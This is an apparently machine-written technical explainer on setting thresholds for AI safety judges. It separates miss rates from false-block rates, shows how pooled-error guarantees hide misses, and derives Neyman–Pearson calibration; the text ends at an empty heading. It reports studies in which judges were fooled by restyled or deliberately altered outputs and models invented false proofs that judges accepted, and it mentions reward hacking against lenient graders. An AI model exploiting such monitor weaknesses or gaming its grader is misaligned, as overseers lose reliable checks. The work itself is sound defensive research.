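# Asymmetric error control for AI judges that approve or reject outputs on safety grounds

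## How a safety judge decides and the two ways it can be wrong

An AI judge is a language model, or a smaller classifier, that checks another model's output against a standard. Companies put judges between a chatbot and its users to catch dangerous instructions, leaked personal data and other breaches of a content policy. Researchers use them to grade mathematical proofs and other answers when there are too many for people to read. The judge's decision is often final in both settings, so an output it passes reaches the user or counts as correct without further review.

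A safety judge can wrongly approve an unsafe output or wrongly reject a safe one. The first mistake usually does more harm, so an operator may want a strict limit on how often it happens and a looser limit, or none, on the second. Asymmetric error control means setting these limits separately and supporting them with statistical evidence.

### What goes into a judge and what comes out

A judge typically receives the user's prompt, the output under review and a written policy that defines unacceptable content. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes this setup for an open-weight model that classifies text against a policy the operator supplies. The guide recommends that the policy include instructions, definitions, criteria for violating and acceptable content, and a few short borderline examples. The operator can ask the model for just a 0 or 1, for the number of the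 broken rule, or for a brief rationale as well.

Other judges return a number, such as a safety score, which is higher when the judge rates the output as safer. Many products instead report a risk score, which carries the same information with the sign flipped.

Two broad kinds of judge are in use in 2026. The first kind, the fine-tuned safety classifier, learns from labelled examples. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one family, which the Qwen team trained on more than 1.19 million samples to classify text as "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". Anthropic runs classifiers on every user request to its Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 models. The classifiers that need the least computation are probes, small models that add almost none because they read the internal activations of the model they monitor. Anthropic's production-grade system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026)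 uses a probe as its first stage and a larger ensemble as its second.

The other kind is a general-purpose model with a policy prompt. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that read the policy in their system prompt and answer BLOCK or ALLOW. An operator can change the policy by rewriting the prompt, without retraining the model, but small changes in wording can also shift the verdicts. Often there is no score to work with, because Anthropic's API for Claude does not expose token probabilities and OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard falls between the two kinds, since OpenAI fine-tuned it to follow any policy. But OpenAI expects a traditional classifier trained on thousands of examples for one task to do better on that task.

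### From a score to a decision

The system uses thresholds to turn a score into an action. With one threshold, it passes every output that scores at or above it and blocks the rest. With two, it passes outputs above the upper threshold, blocks those below the lower one and escalates the rest to a person, who decides.

OpenAI's guide includes a sample spam policy that makes the process easy to follow. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI assistant for a promotional post and the assistant writes "Guaranteed 10,000 new followers overnight!" The policy lists that sentence as a misleading claim, under high-risk spam. The judge reads the request, the post and the policy, and returns a safety score of, say, 0.08. If the operator has set the thresholds at 0.30 and 0.80, the system blocks the post. Had the assistant written "This tool changes lives", which the policy tolerates as a vague benefit statement,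 the score might have been 0.60, and the post would have gone to a person. (The scores and thresholds are invented; the sentences and their classification are OpenAI's. The sample policy also attaches the word "escalate" to phishing and fraud, but there it is an alarm on top of a block.)

Deployed systems vary in how finely an operator can adjust the line between safe and unsafe. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which treats "controversial" outputs as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) instead has a continuous sensitivity setting between 0 and 1. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind used two thresholds to screen user prompts for cyberattacks. Their system accepts the probe's decision when the score is extreme and escalates the uncertain middle, about 8% of cases in one configuration,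 to a larger language model instead of a person.

### The two errors

The table below sorts 100 model outputs by whether they were safe or unsafe and whether the judge approved or rejected them. The counts are calculated from rates that *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) reports for ShieldGemma 9B, an open safety classifier. In the test set, a majority vote of three human annotators had labeled 50 outputs unsafe and 50 safe.

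| | Judge passes | Judge blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe output** | 25 (misses) | 25 (correct blocks) |
| **Safe output** | 45 (correct passes) | 5 (false blocks) |

The miss rate, P(pass | unsafe), is the probability that the judge passes an output given that the output is unsafe. It uses only the first row of the table and is 25 out of 50 here, or 50%. The false-block rate, P(block | safe), uses only the second row and is 5 out of 50, or 10%. When a judge can escalate, the table gains a third column. An unsafe output escalated to a person is not a miss, but it still counts in the miss rate's denominator.

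On the same outputs, HarmBench's classifier missed 12% of the unsafe ones and falsely blocked 22% of the safe ones. Llama Guard 3 missed 4% and falsely blocked 12%, and WildGuard missed 2% and falsely blocked 12%. There were only 50 unsafe outputs, so Llama Guard 3 missed just one more than WildGuard.

Each rate uses only one row, so neither depends on how common unsafe outputs are. Overall agreement with human labels does depend on this, and *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) points out that when most cases are safe, accuracy can stay high even though a judge misses much of the risk.

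### Trading one error for the other

Raising the pass threshold on a safety score lowers the miss rate and raises the false-block rate. How steep the trade is depends on how much the scores of safe and unsafe outputs overlap. A simulation in Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, uses a convenient case: two bell curves of scores with standard deviation 1, one centred at 0 and the other at 2. If the lower curve holds the unsafe outputs, the normal distribution gives these rates:

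| Pass threshold | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 36% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 63% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off at every threshold. It plots the share of unsafe outputs that the judge catches, which is one minus the miss rate, against the false-block rate. A judge that guesses at random lies on the diagonal, and a good one bends towards the top left corner. People often summarise the curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a random safe output scores higher than a random unsafe one. For the two bell curves that area is about 0.92, but the judge still has to block well over half of all safe outputs to get its miss rate down to 1%.

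A judge that returns only a verdict has one point on this graph and no threshold to move. Combining several such judges provides a coarse threshold, because the number of votes to pass can be used as a score. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tried this with three inexpensive models on 1,000 human-graded proofs. A majority vote passed 91.2% of the proofs that human graders had passed, so its false-block rate was about 9%. Requiring all three models to vote to pass made the passes more trustworthy, though human graders had still failed about one in seven of the passed proofs. Grayzel recommends this rule where passing a wrong proof would have serious consequences.

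Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) hypothesize in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that any attempt to let less harmful content through also reduces usefulness or usability. This follows from the ROC curve when the judge is fixed and only the threshold moves, since lowering one error rate raises the other. A better judge has a better curve, so it can reduce both errors at once.

### Why the errors differ in cost

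When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could help a malicious user develop a biological weapon, and that such misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". A false block meant only that someone with an ordinary health question got an answer from Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic therefore had the classifier also block a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless. In August 2026 the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks to Opus 5 by about 85%. Anthropic verified that the new classifier still generally flags harmful requests, but did not publish how often it misses them, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from a more lenient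 standard.

Correctness checks have the same asymmetry. A mathematician can check and resubmit a correct proof that gets rejected, but a false theorem that gets accepted can end up as a step in a later proof. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level mathematics, some AI models that were asked to prove a false statement invented algebra to do it, for instance by treating the polynomials in two variables as a principal ideal domain, which they are not. Nearly every frontier AI judge gave these "proofs" 0.9 out of 1.0.

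The damage compounds when the judge's decisions feed back into training. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model samples many answers, a checker rewards the ones it accepts, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) therefore treats silently accepting a wrong answer as the dangerous error, because it leads more directly to reward hacking than a wrongful rejection does. In reward hacking, the model learns to exploit a flaw in its grader. Judges also seem to wrongly accept answers more often than they wrongly reject them. *SLMJury* (2026) found that roughly 60–65% of the errors of its three best small judges were acceptances of an incorrect answer.

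The operator still decides which of the two errors matters more. When choosing thresholds for Gemini, Kramár and colleagues gave the most weight to false alarms on harmless traffic. Requests for offensive hacking closely resemble requests for defensive security work, and somewhat resemble everyday coding, so a probe that flags too readily would interrupt many legitimate users.

### Calibration: setting a threshold from evidence

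An operator has to estimate a judge's true miss rate from a calibration set, because it can't be worked out from the judge's scores alone. The set consists of outputs that people have labelled safe or unsafe and that were not used to build the judge, since a judge tends to do better on examples it has already learned from. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses about 500 fresh examples in its introductory case. Only the unsafe examples count when setting a limit on misses, and these are often the hardest to collect.

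The operator chooses α, the highest error rate they will accept, for example a miss rate of 5%. The Neyman–Pearson approach, which Tong and colleagues adapt to ordinary classifiers, caps the rate of the worse error at α and then makes the other error as rare as possible.

The second number, δ, is the accepted chance that an unlucky calibration set leads to a threshold that is too lenient. The set is a random draw, and if its unsafe outputs are unusually easy to catch, the judge looks better than it is. Tong and colleagues' algorithm uses α = 5% and δ = 5% by default. With these values, if a hundred operators each drew their own calibration set and followed the procedure, on average no more than five would deploy a rule with a true miss rate above 5%. This is a high-probability guarantee about the rule that the operator deploys. The basic conformal method of Angelopoulos and Bates instead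 keeps the error rate below α on average over all possible calibration draws, so any single operator's rule may exceed it.

Both kinds of guarantee assume that the calibration set resembles what comes later. The usual minimum is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration outputs together with the future ones would not change their joint distribution. Exchangeable outputs all follow the same distribution but need not be independent, as *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. For example, outputs drawn at random without replacement from a single log are exchangeable but not independent. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) treats exchangeability as a weaker assumption than the textbook one of independent, identically distributed data. High-probability methods generally require independent draws. *Neyman-Pearson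 Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) assumes independence within each class but allows the proportion of unsafe cases to change after calibration, provided that the distribution within the unsafe class stays the same.

A judge's miss rate can vary widely with the kind of unsafe material it sees. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on a curated set of violations and found a miss rate of 15% and a false-block rate of 9%. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of malicious instructions planted in the data that an AI agent reads, the miss rate was 46% and the false-block rate was 10%. An operator who calibrated the judge on the first kind of material and then encountered the second would have about three times as many misses as expected. The operator would get no warning from blocked users' complaints, because the false-block rate hardly changed.

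### The same error under different names

Papers name these errors differently, and some use the same name for opposite errors, because they define "positive" differently. In guardrail research, a positive is usually an output the judge flags, so *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for guardrails, counts unsafe content that the judge lets through as a false negative. In answer checking, a positive is an answer the checker accepts, so *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifiers in training, counts a wrong answer that the checker lets through as a false positive.

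Statisticians use a third convention. Tong and colleagues note that class labels are arbitrary and call whichever error has priority the type I error. They also call the type I error rate the "false positive rate", so a reader who applies their method to safety will call misses by the name that guardrail papers give to false blocks. Readers can reliably tell which error a paper means by checking which class it labels 1 and whether its scores rise with safety or with risk.

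| Source | Name for a miss | Name for a false block |
|---|---|---|
| *TRACE*, Anthropic, Kramár and colleagues | false negative | false positive (on harmless traffic, also "overtriggering") |
| Jawad and colleagues | missed attack | the shortfall in the "benign pass rate" |
| Kuamr and colleagues | residual risk | false positive, part of "usability loss" |
| *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* | missed risk | false alarm |
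| *Checking the Checkers*, *SLMJury*, Grayzel | false positive | false negative |
| Tong and colleagues, Rava and Gang (with unsafe as the first class) | type I error | type II error |

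## Which error rate a safety guarantee should bound

A guarantee that a judge errs "at most 1% of the time" could mean 1% of its decisions, 1% of the outputs it passes, or 1% of the unsafe outputs it receives. Five error rates are in common use, and a judge can stay under 1% on one while far exceeding it on another.

### Five rates from the same decisions

Suppose a chatbot produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are unsafe. The judge decides 9,000 of them and escalates the other 1,000 to a person. (The numbers are invented.)

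| | Passed | Blocked | Escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe** | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| **Safe** | 8,880 | 60 | 960 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 8,910 | 90 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

| Rate | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled error | wrong decisions ÷ all decisions | 90 / 9,000 = 1% |
| Miss rate, P(pass \| unsafe) | unsafe passes ÷ all unsafe outputs | 30 / 100 = 30% |
| Selective miss rate, P(pass \| unsafe, decided) | unsafe passes ÷ unsafe outputs the judge decided | 30 / 60 = 50% |
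| Unsafe share of passes, P(unsafe \| pass) | unsafe passes ÷ all passes | 30 / 8,910 = 0.34% |
| Unsafe passes as a share of all traffic | unsafe passes ÷ all outputs | 30 / 10,000 = 0.3% |

Four of the five rates have the same numerator, the 30 unsafe outputs that reached users. These rates range from 0.3% to 50% because their denominators differ.

The three small figures look less reassuring next to those of a judge that passes everything. That judge would make 100 wrong decisions in 10,000, so its pooled error would also be 1%. Unsafe outputs would make up 1% of its passes and 1% of all traffic, but its miss rate would be 100%.

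Pooled error hides misses because it is a weighted average. If w is the share of the judge's decisions that concern unsafe outputs, then

pooled error = w × (selective miss rate) + (1 − w) × (selective false-block rate),

where the selective false-block rate is the share of decided safe outputs that the judge blocks. In the example w is 60 out of 9,000, or 0.67%, so the 50% selective miss rate adds only a third of a percentage point to the pooled error. A limit α on pooled error guarantees only that the selective miss rate is at most α/w, and when α is larger than w it guarantees nothing at all. With α at 1%, the judge may make 90 wrong decisions, and it has only 60 unsafe outputs to get wrong. To push the selective miss rate down to 5% through pooled error alone, the operator would have to allow just three wrong decisions in 9,000. Rava and Gang give the same warning in general form: the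 pooled rate can be small while the error is large in a class that contributes few decisions.

The miss rate and the selective miss rate differ in how they treat escalation. The miss rate equals the selective miss rate times the share of unsafe outputs that the judge decides, here 50% × 60% = 30%. A judge can therefore lower its miss rate by escalating more. Whether that makes users safer depends on the reviewers. If they wrongly release a tenth of the 40 unsafe outputs they receive, 34 unsafe outputs reach users instead of 30. The selective miss rate can fall even when the judge approves just as many unsafe outputs. If the judge blocked those 40 outputs itself, its selective miss rate would drop from 50% to 30%, but it would still approve the same 30 unsafe outputs.

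### When unsafe outputs become more common

Bayes' rule connects the unsafe share of passes to the class-conditional rates, which are the rates calculated within the unsafe outputs or within the safe ones. Let π be the proportion of outputs that are unsafe, m the miss rate, and s the probability that the judge passes a safe output. Then

P(unsafe | pass) = πm / (πm + (1 − π)s).

Equivalently, the odds that a passed output is unsafe are the odds before judging, π/(1 − π), multiplied by m/s. In the example, m is 0.30 and s is 8,880/9,900, or about 0.90, so m/s is about a third. A pass from this judge therefore cuts the odds that an output is unsafe to about a third of what they were before judging, for any π.

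The next table keeps the judge's behaviour within each class fixed and changes only the mix of traffic.

| Unsafe outputs in traffic | Miss rate | Selective miss rate | Unsafe share of passes | Pooled error | Unsafe passes in all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% | 50% | 0.03% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 30% | 50% | 0.34% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 30% | 50% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 6.0% |

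An operator might find that 0.34% of approved outputs are unsafe on ordinary traffic. If a fifth of the outputs the judge reviewed in a later week were unsafe, that share would rise about 23-fold, even though the judge had not changed. Attackers can cause this increase by sending more malicious requests.

The same arithmetic applies to the outputs a judge flags. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a study that planted faults in clinical cases, the strongest judge was about 33 times as likely to flag a faulty case as a sound one. If 1% of cases were faulty, 25% of its warnings would identify real faults, rising to 63% if 5% were faulty.

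### What human-agreement guarantees bound

Several methods now let a judge abstain when it is unsure and guarantee that its remaining decisions agree with human ones. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a well-known version for pairwise comparison, where the judge reads two answers to a question and picks the one that people would prefer. The guarantee is

P(judge agrees with human | judge decides) ≥ 1 − α,

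and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. The quantity it limits is pooled error.

The method needs a confidence score for each comparison and a threshold below which the judge abstains. To get the score, Jung and colleagues prompt the judge several times, each time with a few example preferences representing a different human annotator, and average the probabilities it gives to each answer. To set the threshold, they start from a strict value such as 0.999 and lower it in steps. At each step, they count the disagreements among the calibration comparisons that the judge would decide and calculate an exact upper confidence limit on the true disagreement rate. They stop when lowering the threshold further would push that limit above α. They also chain several judges together, so that a cheap model decides the easy comparisons and passes the others to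 a stronger one.

They tested this on human preferences between summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, δ of 10% and 500 calibration examples. The chain of judges decided 55.7% of comparisons and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Choosing GPT-4's threshold from the raw calibration error, with no allowance for chance, gave almost the same coverage but met the target in only 47.5% of splits. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) points out that this kind of method assumes higher confidence goes with better agreement, a pattern that can fail on new data.

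*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) offers an average guarantee on the same quantity. Its judge reads each pair of answers in both orders, and its uncertainty is highest when the averaged preference is close to even. With the error limit α set at 10%, each correct decision in the calibration set adds 0.1 to a total and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. The method picks the loosest threshold that leaves a total of at least 1, so a threshold that lets through no errors needs at least 10 correct decisions, and each error requires nine more. Across three benchmarks and four judges, the error rate among decided comparisons was 9.7–9.9%, and coverage ranged from 25% to 98%.

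The guarantee limits pooled error, which counts every wrong decision equally. That makes sense for pairwise comparison, where "A" and "B" only record which answer came first and wrongly choosing A is no worse than wrongly choosing B, but much less sense when the labels are "safe" and "unsafe". *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) extends the guarantee to single verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect" and adds a web search before the judge abstains on a hard case, but it still limits pooled error.

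If the proportions in the 10,000-output example are the judge's true rates, the judge satisfies a human-agreement guarantee with α at 1%, even though it passes half of the unsafe outputs it decides. With α at 10%, the level in most of the SCOPE results, the judge could make 900 wrong decisions and still satisfy the guarantee. It could pass all 60 unsafe outputs and block 840 safe ones.

Badshah and colleagues also tested SCOPE on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of human preferences between harmful and safe responses. With the error limit α set at 10%, two judges decided 14% and 20% of the comparisons, and the error stayed below the limit. But an error in this test means preferring the wrong one of two responses, so the result does not give a miss rate for a judge that sees one output at a time. Badshah and colleagues leave such judges to future work.

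### How unequal the two errors are in practice

Judges that have been tested often wrongly approve outputs at a very different rate than they wrongly reject them. If the two rates were equal, a limit on the pooled error rate would be harmless, because the pooled rate would equal each of them.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested language models as judges of feedback on student code. They collected 366 incorrect Python programs from high-school assignments, had 14 models write feedback on each, and had all 14 judge every piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. The judges typically recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback, so their false-block rate was below 4% and their miss rate was above 75%.

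Invalid feedback was rare, so overall accuracy hid how often judges missed it. A judge that recognized 96% of valid feedback and 25% of invalid feedback would agree with the experts on about 91% of items, while one that called everything valid would agree on 92.5%.

Jain and colleagues tried two remedies, the first of which was voting. A majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A "minority veto", which rejects an item if at least four judges call it invalid, caught 30.9% while still passing 95.5% of the valid feedback. The veto still missed 69% of the invalid feedback. More than a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught them.

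The second remedy was a regression that corrects for the judges' leniency. If a model's feedback is valid with probability g, and a judge recognises valid feedback with probability v⁺ and invalid feedback with probability v⁻, then the judge approves a share

P = g·v⁺ + (1 − g)(1 − v⁻)

of that model's feedback. Jain and colleagues fitted these quantities for all models and judges together, using the human labels as anchors. With labels for five models, the largest error in estimating g for the sixth was 1.2 percentage points, about half that of the best voting rule. This is useful for comparing models, but it cannot tell an operator which pieces of feedback are invalid, so it cannot serve as a gate.

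*Catching One in Five* (2026) traces this kind of correction to an estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. For a single judge, solving the equation gives g = (P − 1 + v⁻)/(v⁺ + v⁻ − 1). A judge that misses most bad outputs also gives a poor estimate of how many there are. With v⁺ at 0.96 and v⁻ at 0.25, the denominator is only 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in the approval rate becomes an error of almost five percentage points in g.

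Not every judge leans towards approval. For *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) put 1,124 questions about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to four chatbots and labelled the 4,496 answers by whether they upheld the relevant right. Four models then judged the 3,356 answers that had been clearly labelled "aligned" or "misaligned". The rates below come from the paper's counts for its more detailed prompt without examples and treat "misaligned" as the unsafe class.

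| Judge | Pooled error | Selective miss rate | Selective false-block rate | Unsafe share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.8% | 10.2% | 11.2% | 5.3% |
| Grok-4-1-fast | 11.4% | 20.9% | 6.8% | 9.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 11.7% | 18.0% | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| Fanar-C-2-27B | 14.9% | 74.3% | 0.9% | 15.1% |

The pooled error rates of GPT-4o-mini and Grok differ by half a percentage point, but Grok missed twice as many of the misaligned answers. Fanar, a Qatari model, missed three quarters of the misaligned answers it judged, yet its pooled error rate was only 14.9% and its weighted F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, was a respectable 0.82.

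About a third of the answers in this test were misaligned, far more than most operators would see. If only 1% of the decided answers were misaligned and each judge kept the same error rates on aligned and misaligned answers, pooled error would be about 11% for GPT-4o-mini and 1.6% for Fanar. An operator choosing by pooled error would therefore pick Fanar, which misses 74% of misaligned answers, over GPT-4o-mini, which misses 10%.

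Fanar is also a real example of the gap between the miss rate and the selective miss rate. Its provider's safety filter refused many requests, so Fanar judged only 428 of the 1,098 misaligned answers, and it passed 318 of those. If an operator sent every refusal to a person, the miss rate would be 318 out of 1,098, or 29%, but the selective miss rate would still be 318 out of 428, or 74%.

The judges disagreed even more about borderline answers. Raad and colleagues labelled 711 answers as partially aligned. Given the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini called 62% of these misaligned, while Fanar called 91% aligned. A limitation of all these figures is that the same two people wrote the questions and labelled the answers.

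A judge can also miss most harmful outputs even when its flags are usually right. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 model outputs. When the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct flagged an output as harmful, it was right 94% of the time, but it missed 83% of the harmful outputs. HarmBench's dedicated classifier missed only 2.6% of them, but about one in six of its flags was wrong.

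### When the style of the outputs changes

A judge's class-conditional error rates can shift even when only the wording of the outputs changes. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite their 100 test outputs in other styles while keeping the content. Human annotators labelled the rewritten outputs almost exactly as before, but when the outputs read like stories, the miss rate of HarmBench's classifier rose from 12% to 36%, ShieldGemma's from 50% to 70% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3's miss rate instead fell from 4% to 2%, while its false-block rate rose from 12% to 18%.

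In this small test, WildGuard's misses rose from one to six, but its pooled error rose only from 7% to 9% because it also blocked fewer safe outputs. An operator would notice little of the increase in misses from the pooled error. The researchers also ran three tests with outputs they had altered to mislead the judges, and WildGuard passed every unsafe output in two of them.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse performance on the outputs of attacked models. The researchers gathered 6,642 human labels for responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four established judges did little better than guessing. For one judge and one attacked model, the area under the ROC curve was between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance, so changing the threshold would not make that judge reliable.

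The "coin flip" result comes from responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, though, so it does not describe judges on ordinary traffic. People labelled 6,642 of these responses, and 5,205 were harmless. Because the sample contains none of the harmful responses that the first judge missed, it is better evidence about false alarms than about misses. False alarms matter in safety research because they inflate the reported success of attacks. In one comparison, the attack that looked most successful became the least successful once the researchers multiplied its success rate by the share of the judge's flags that were correct.

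Most of the judges in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The size and even the direction of the imbalance vary so much between judges that an operator has to measure both error rates for the judge they plan to use.

### Matching the rate to the need

Pooled error is a reasonable target when the two kinds of mistake are about equally bad, as in choosing the better of two answers, but this is rarely true of safety checks.

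The miss rate is usually the best default for a safety gate. It is the share of unsafe outputs that get through, and attackers cannot change it just by sending more of the same material. Bounding it also bounds unsafe passes as a share of all traffic, which equal the miss rate times π. If the miss rate is at most 5%, unsafe passes make up at most 5% of traffic under any mix, and at most 0.05% when one output in a hundred is unsafe. Escalated outputs never count as misses, even if a reviewer wrongly approves them, so the operator also needs to check the reviewers' error rate.

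The selective miss rate is more suitable when the judge's decisions have to be reliable on their own. In an automated evaluation, for example, abstentions may drop out of the results, so the published figures cover only the cases the judge decided. Rava and Gang's two-threshold procedure bounds this rate.

There is a good case for bounding the unsafe share of passes when someone relies on individual passed outputs. A mathematician who takes a proof from a collection that a judge has approved wants to know the chance that this proof is wrong. A figure like Grayzel's one in seven for unanimously approved proofs gives that chance, and the miss rate does not. A team that trains a model on approved outputs also needs to know what share of them is unsafe. Holding this share fixed forces the operator to tighten the threshold when unsafe outputs become more common, whereas a limit on the miss rate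 lets the number of unsafe passes grow. Conformal selection methods can bound the unsafe share.

However, an operator can meet the limit without blocking anything. When 1% of outputs are unsafe, a judge that passes everything has an unsafe share of 1% among its passes. Adding harmless outputs also lowers the unsafe share. If the chatbot in the example also produced 8,910 harmless greetings and the judge passed them all, the unsafe share of passes would halve, but the same 30 unsafe outputs would reach users.

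Measuring unsafe passes as a share of all traffic helps with planning, because multiplying that share by volume gives the expected number of incidents. At 0.3%, a service that produces a million outputs a day would release 3,000 unsafe ones daily. This rate, too, can be low just because unsafe outputs are rare. An operator who can assign a loss to each kind of error may prefer to minimise expected loss instead of capping any one rate.

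An operator who can put a ceiling on π can derive a limit on the unsafe share of passes from a limit on the miss rate. Suppose the operator in the example wants at most one unsafe output per 1,000 passes, and the judge still passes about 90% of safe outputs. By Bayes' rule, the miss rate must be no higher than 8.9% if unsafe outputs never exceed 1% of traffic, or 1.7% if they could reach 5%.

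## Setting a pass threshold from labelled unsafe outputs

Once an operator has chosen a limit α for the miss rate, they need a threshold that keeps to the limit and blocks as few safe outputs as possible. In the simplest case, the judge gives each output a safety score and applies one threshold. Adding a second threshold, with an undecided zone between the two, builds on the same arithmetic. The operator sets the threshold using outputs that people have labelled unsafe, and the number of these outputs determines how strict a limit the operator can support.

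### The Neyman–Pearson problem

The operator wants to

maximise P(pass | safe) subject to P(pass | unsafe) ≤ α.

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved the equivalent problem for hypothesis tests in 1933. Suppose the operator knew how often each possible output x occurs among safe outputs, f_safe(x), and among unsafe ones, f_unsafe(x). The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that the best rule passes x when the likelihood ratio

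f_safe(x) / f_unsafe(x)

is above a cutoff C, with C set so that a share α of unsafe outputs gets through. (If many outputs have the same ratio, no cutoff may hit α exactly, and the best rule then passes outputs at the boundary at random.)

It helps to think of α as a budget. Passing x spends f_unsafe(x) of the budget and buys f_safe(x) of correctly passed outputs, so the operator should start with the outputs that offer the best value and stop when the budget runs out. The proof compares this rule with any other rule that respects the limit. Where the two differ, the lemma's rule passes outputs with f_safe at or above C × f_unsafe, and the other rule passes outputs with f_safe at or below C × f_unsafe. Adding up the differences over all outputs gives

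(extra safe outputs passed) ≥ C × (extra unsafe outputs passed).

The right-hand side cannot be negative, because the lemma's rule uses the whole budget and the other rule uses no more than that. So no other rule passes more safe outputs.

*Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2020) shows that the rule that minimises pooled error uses the same ratio, but with a cutoff of π/(1 − π), the odds that an output is unsafe. This cutoff is very lenient when unsafe outputs are rare. In the earlier example, the scores form two bell curves, with unsafe outputs centred at 0 and safe ones at 2. If the two classes are equally common, minimising pooled error puts the threshold at 1.00 and misses 16% of unsafe outputs. If only 1% of outputs are unsafe, the threshold drops to −1.30 and the rule misses 90% of them. A 5% limit on the miss rate puts the threshold at 1.64, whatever the share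 of unsafe outputs.

Nobody knows the two distributions for real text, so the operator uses the judge's score in place of the likelihood ratio. Only the order of the scores matters, so any score that rises with the ratio leads to the same rule, even if it is not an accurate probability. If the score orders outputs badly, the operator can still keep the miss rate below α, but will block more safe outputs than necessary.

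A better score can help far more than a better threshold. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested this on judges of mathematical solutions, though they limited the opposite error, the rejection of valid solutions. They held that error to 5% on Putnam100, a set of competition problems. When the score was the share of repeated judgments that voted to reject, the judge passed 62% of the invalid solutions, and sampling more votes eventually stopped helping. Their own system, in which one model proposes specific errors and another checks each one, passed 30%, or 10% after further training of the checker. The 5% was observed in the test data, with no allowance for chance, so it does not guarantee the same rate on new solutions.

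### The umbrella algorithm

Tong and colleagues developed a procedure that does make this allowance. They call it an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces a score. For a safety judge it has five steps:

1. Set aside unsafe outputs that played no part in building the judge. Tong and colleagues train the scorer themselves, so they use half of their unsafe examples for training and half for calibration. An operator with a ready-made judge can use all of them for calibration, unless some of them helped to tune its prompt.
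2. Score the n calibration outputs and sort the scores from lowest to highest: T(1) ≤ T(2) ≤ … ≤ T(n).
3. For each rank k from 1 to n, calculate v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n − j), summing over j from k to n. Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n.
4. Find the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ.
5. Pass a new output only if its score is above T(k) for that k.

The quantity v(k) is the chance that a threshold at T(k) has a true miss rate above α. It falls as k rises, so the smallest acceptable k gives the most lenient threshold and the fewest false blocks. This calculation does not use the safe outputs, which the operator needs only to measure the resulting false-block rate.

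Let q be the score that exactly a share α of all unsafe outputs would exceed. The operator doesn't know q, but a threshold is too lenient exactly when it is below q. The threshold T(k) is therefore too lenient exactly when at least k of the n calibration scores are below q. Each score falls below q with probability 1 − α, independently of the others, so the chance that exactly j of them do is C(n, j)(1 − α)^j α^(n − j). Adding up these chances from j = k to j = n gives v(k).

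The argument holds whatever the shape of the score distribution. If many outputs share a score, as with a judge that gives grades from 1 to 10, v(k) can overstate the chance of a violation. The guarantee still holds, but the threshold may be stricter than necessary.

v(k) can also be calculated from the number of unsafe calibration outputs that pass. With a threshold at T(k), n − k of them pass, and v(k) is the probability that a binomial variable with n trials and success probability α is at most n − k.

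### An example with 100 unsafe outputs

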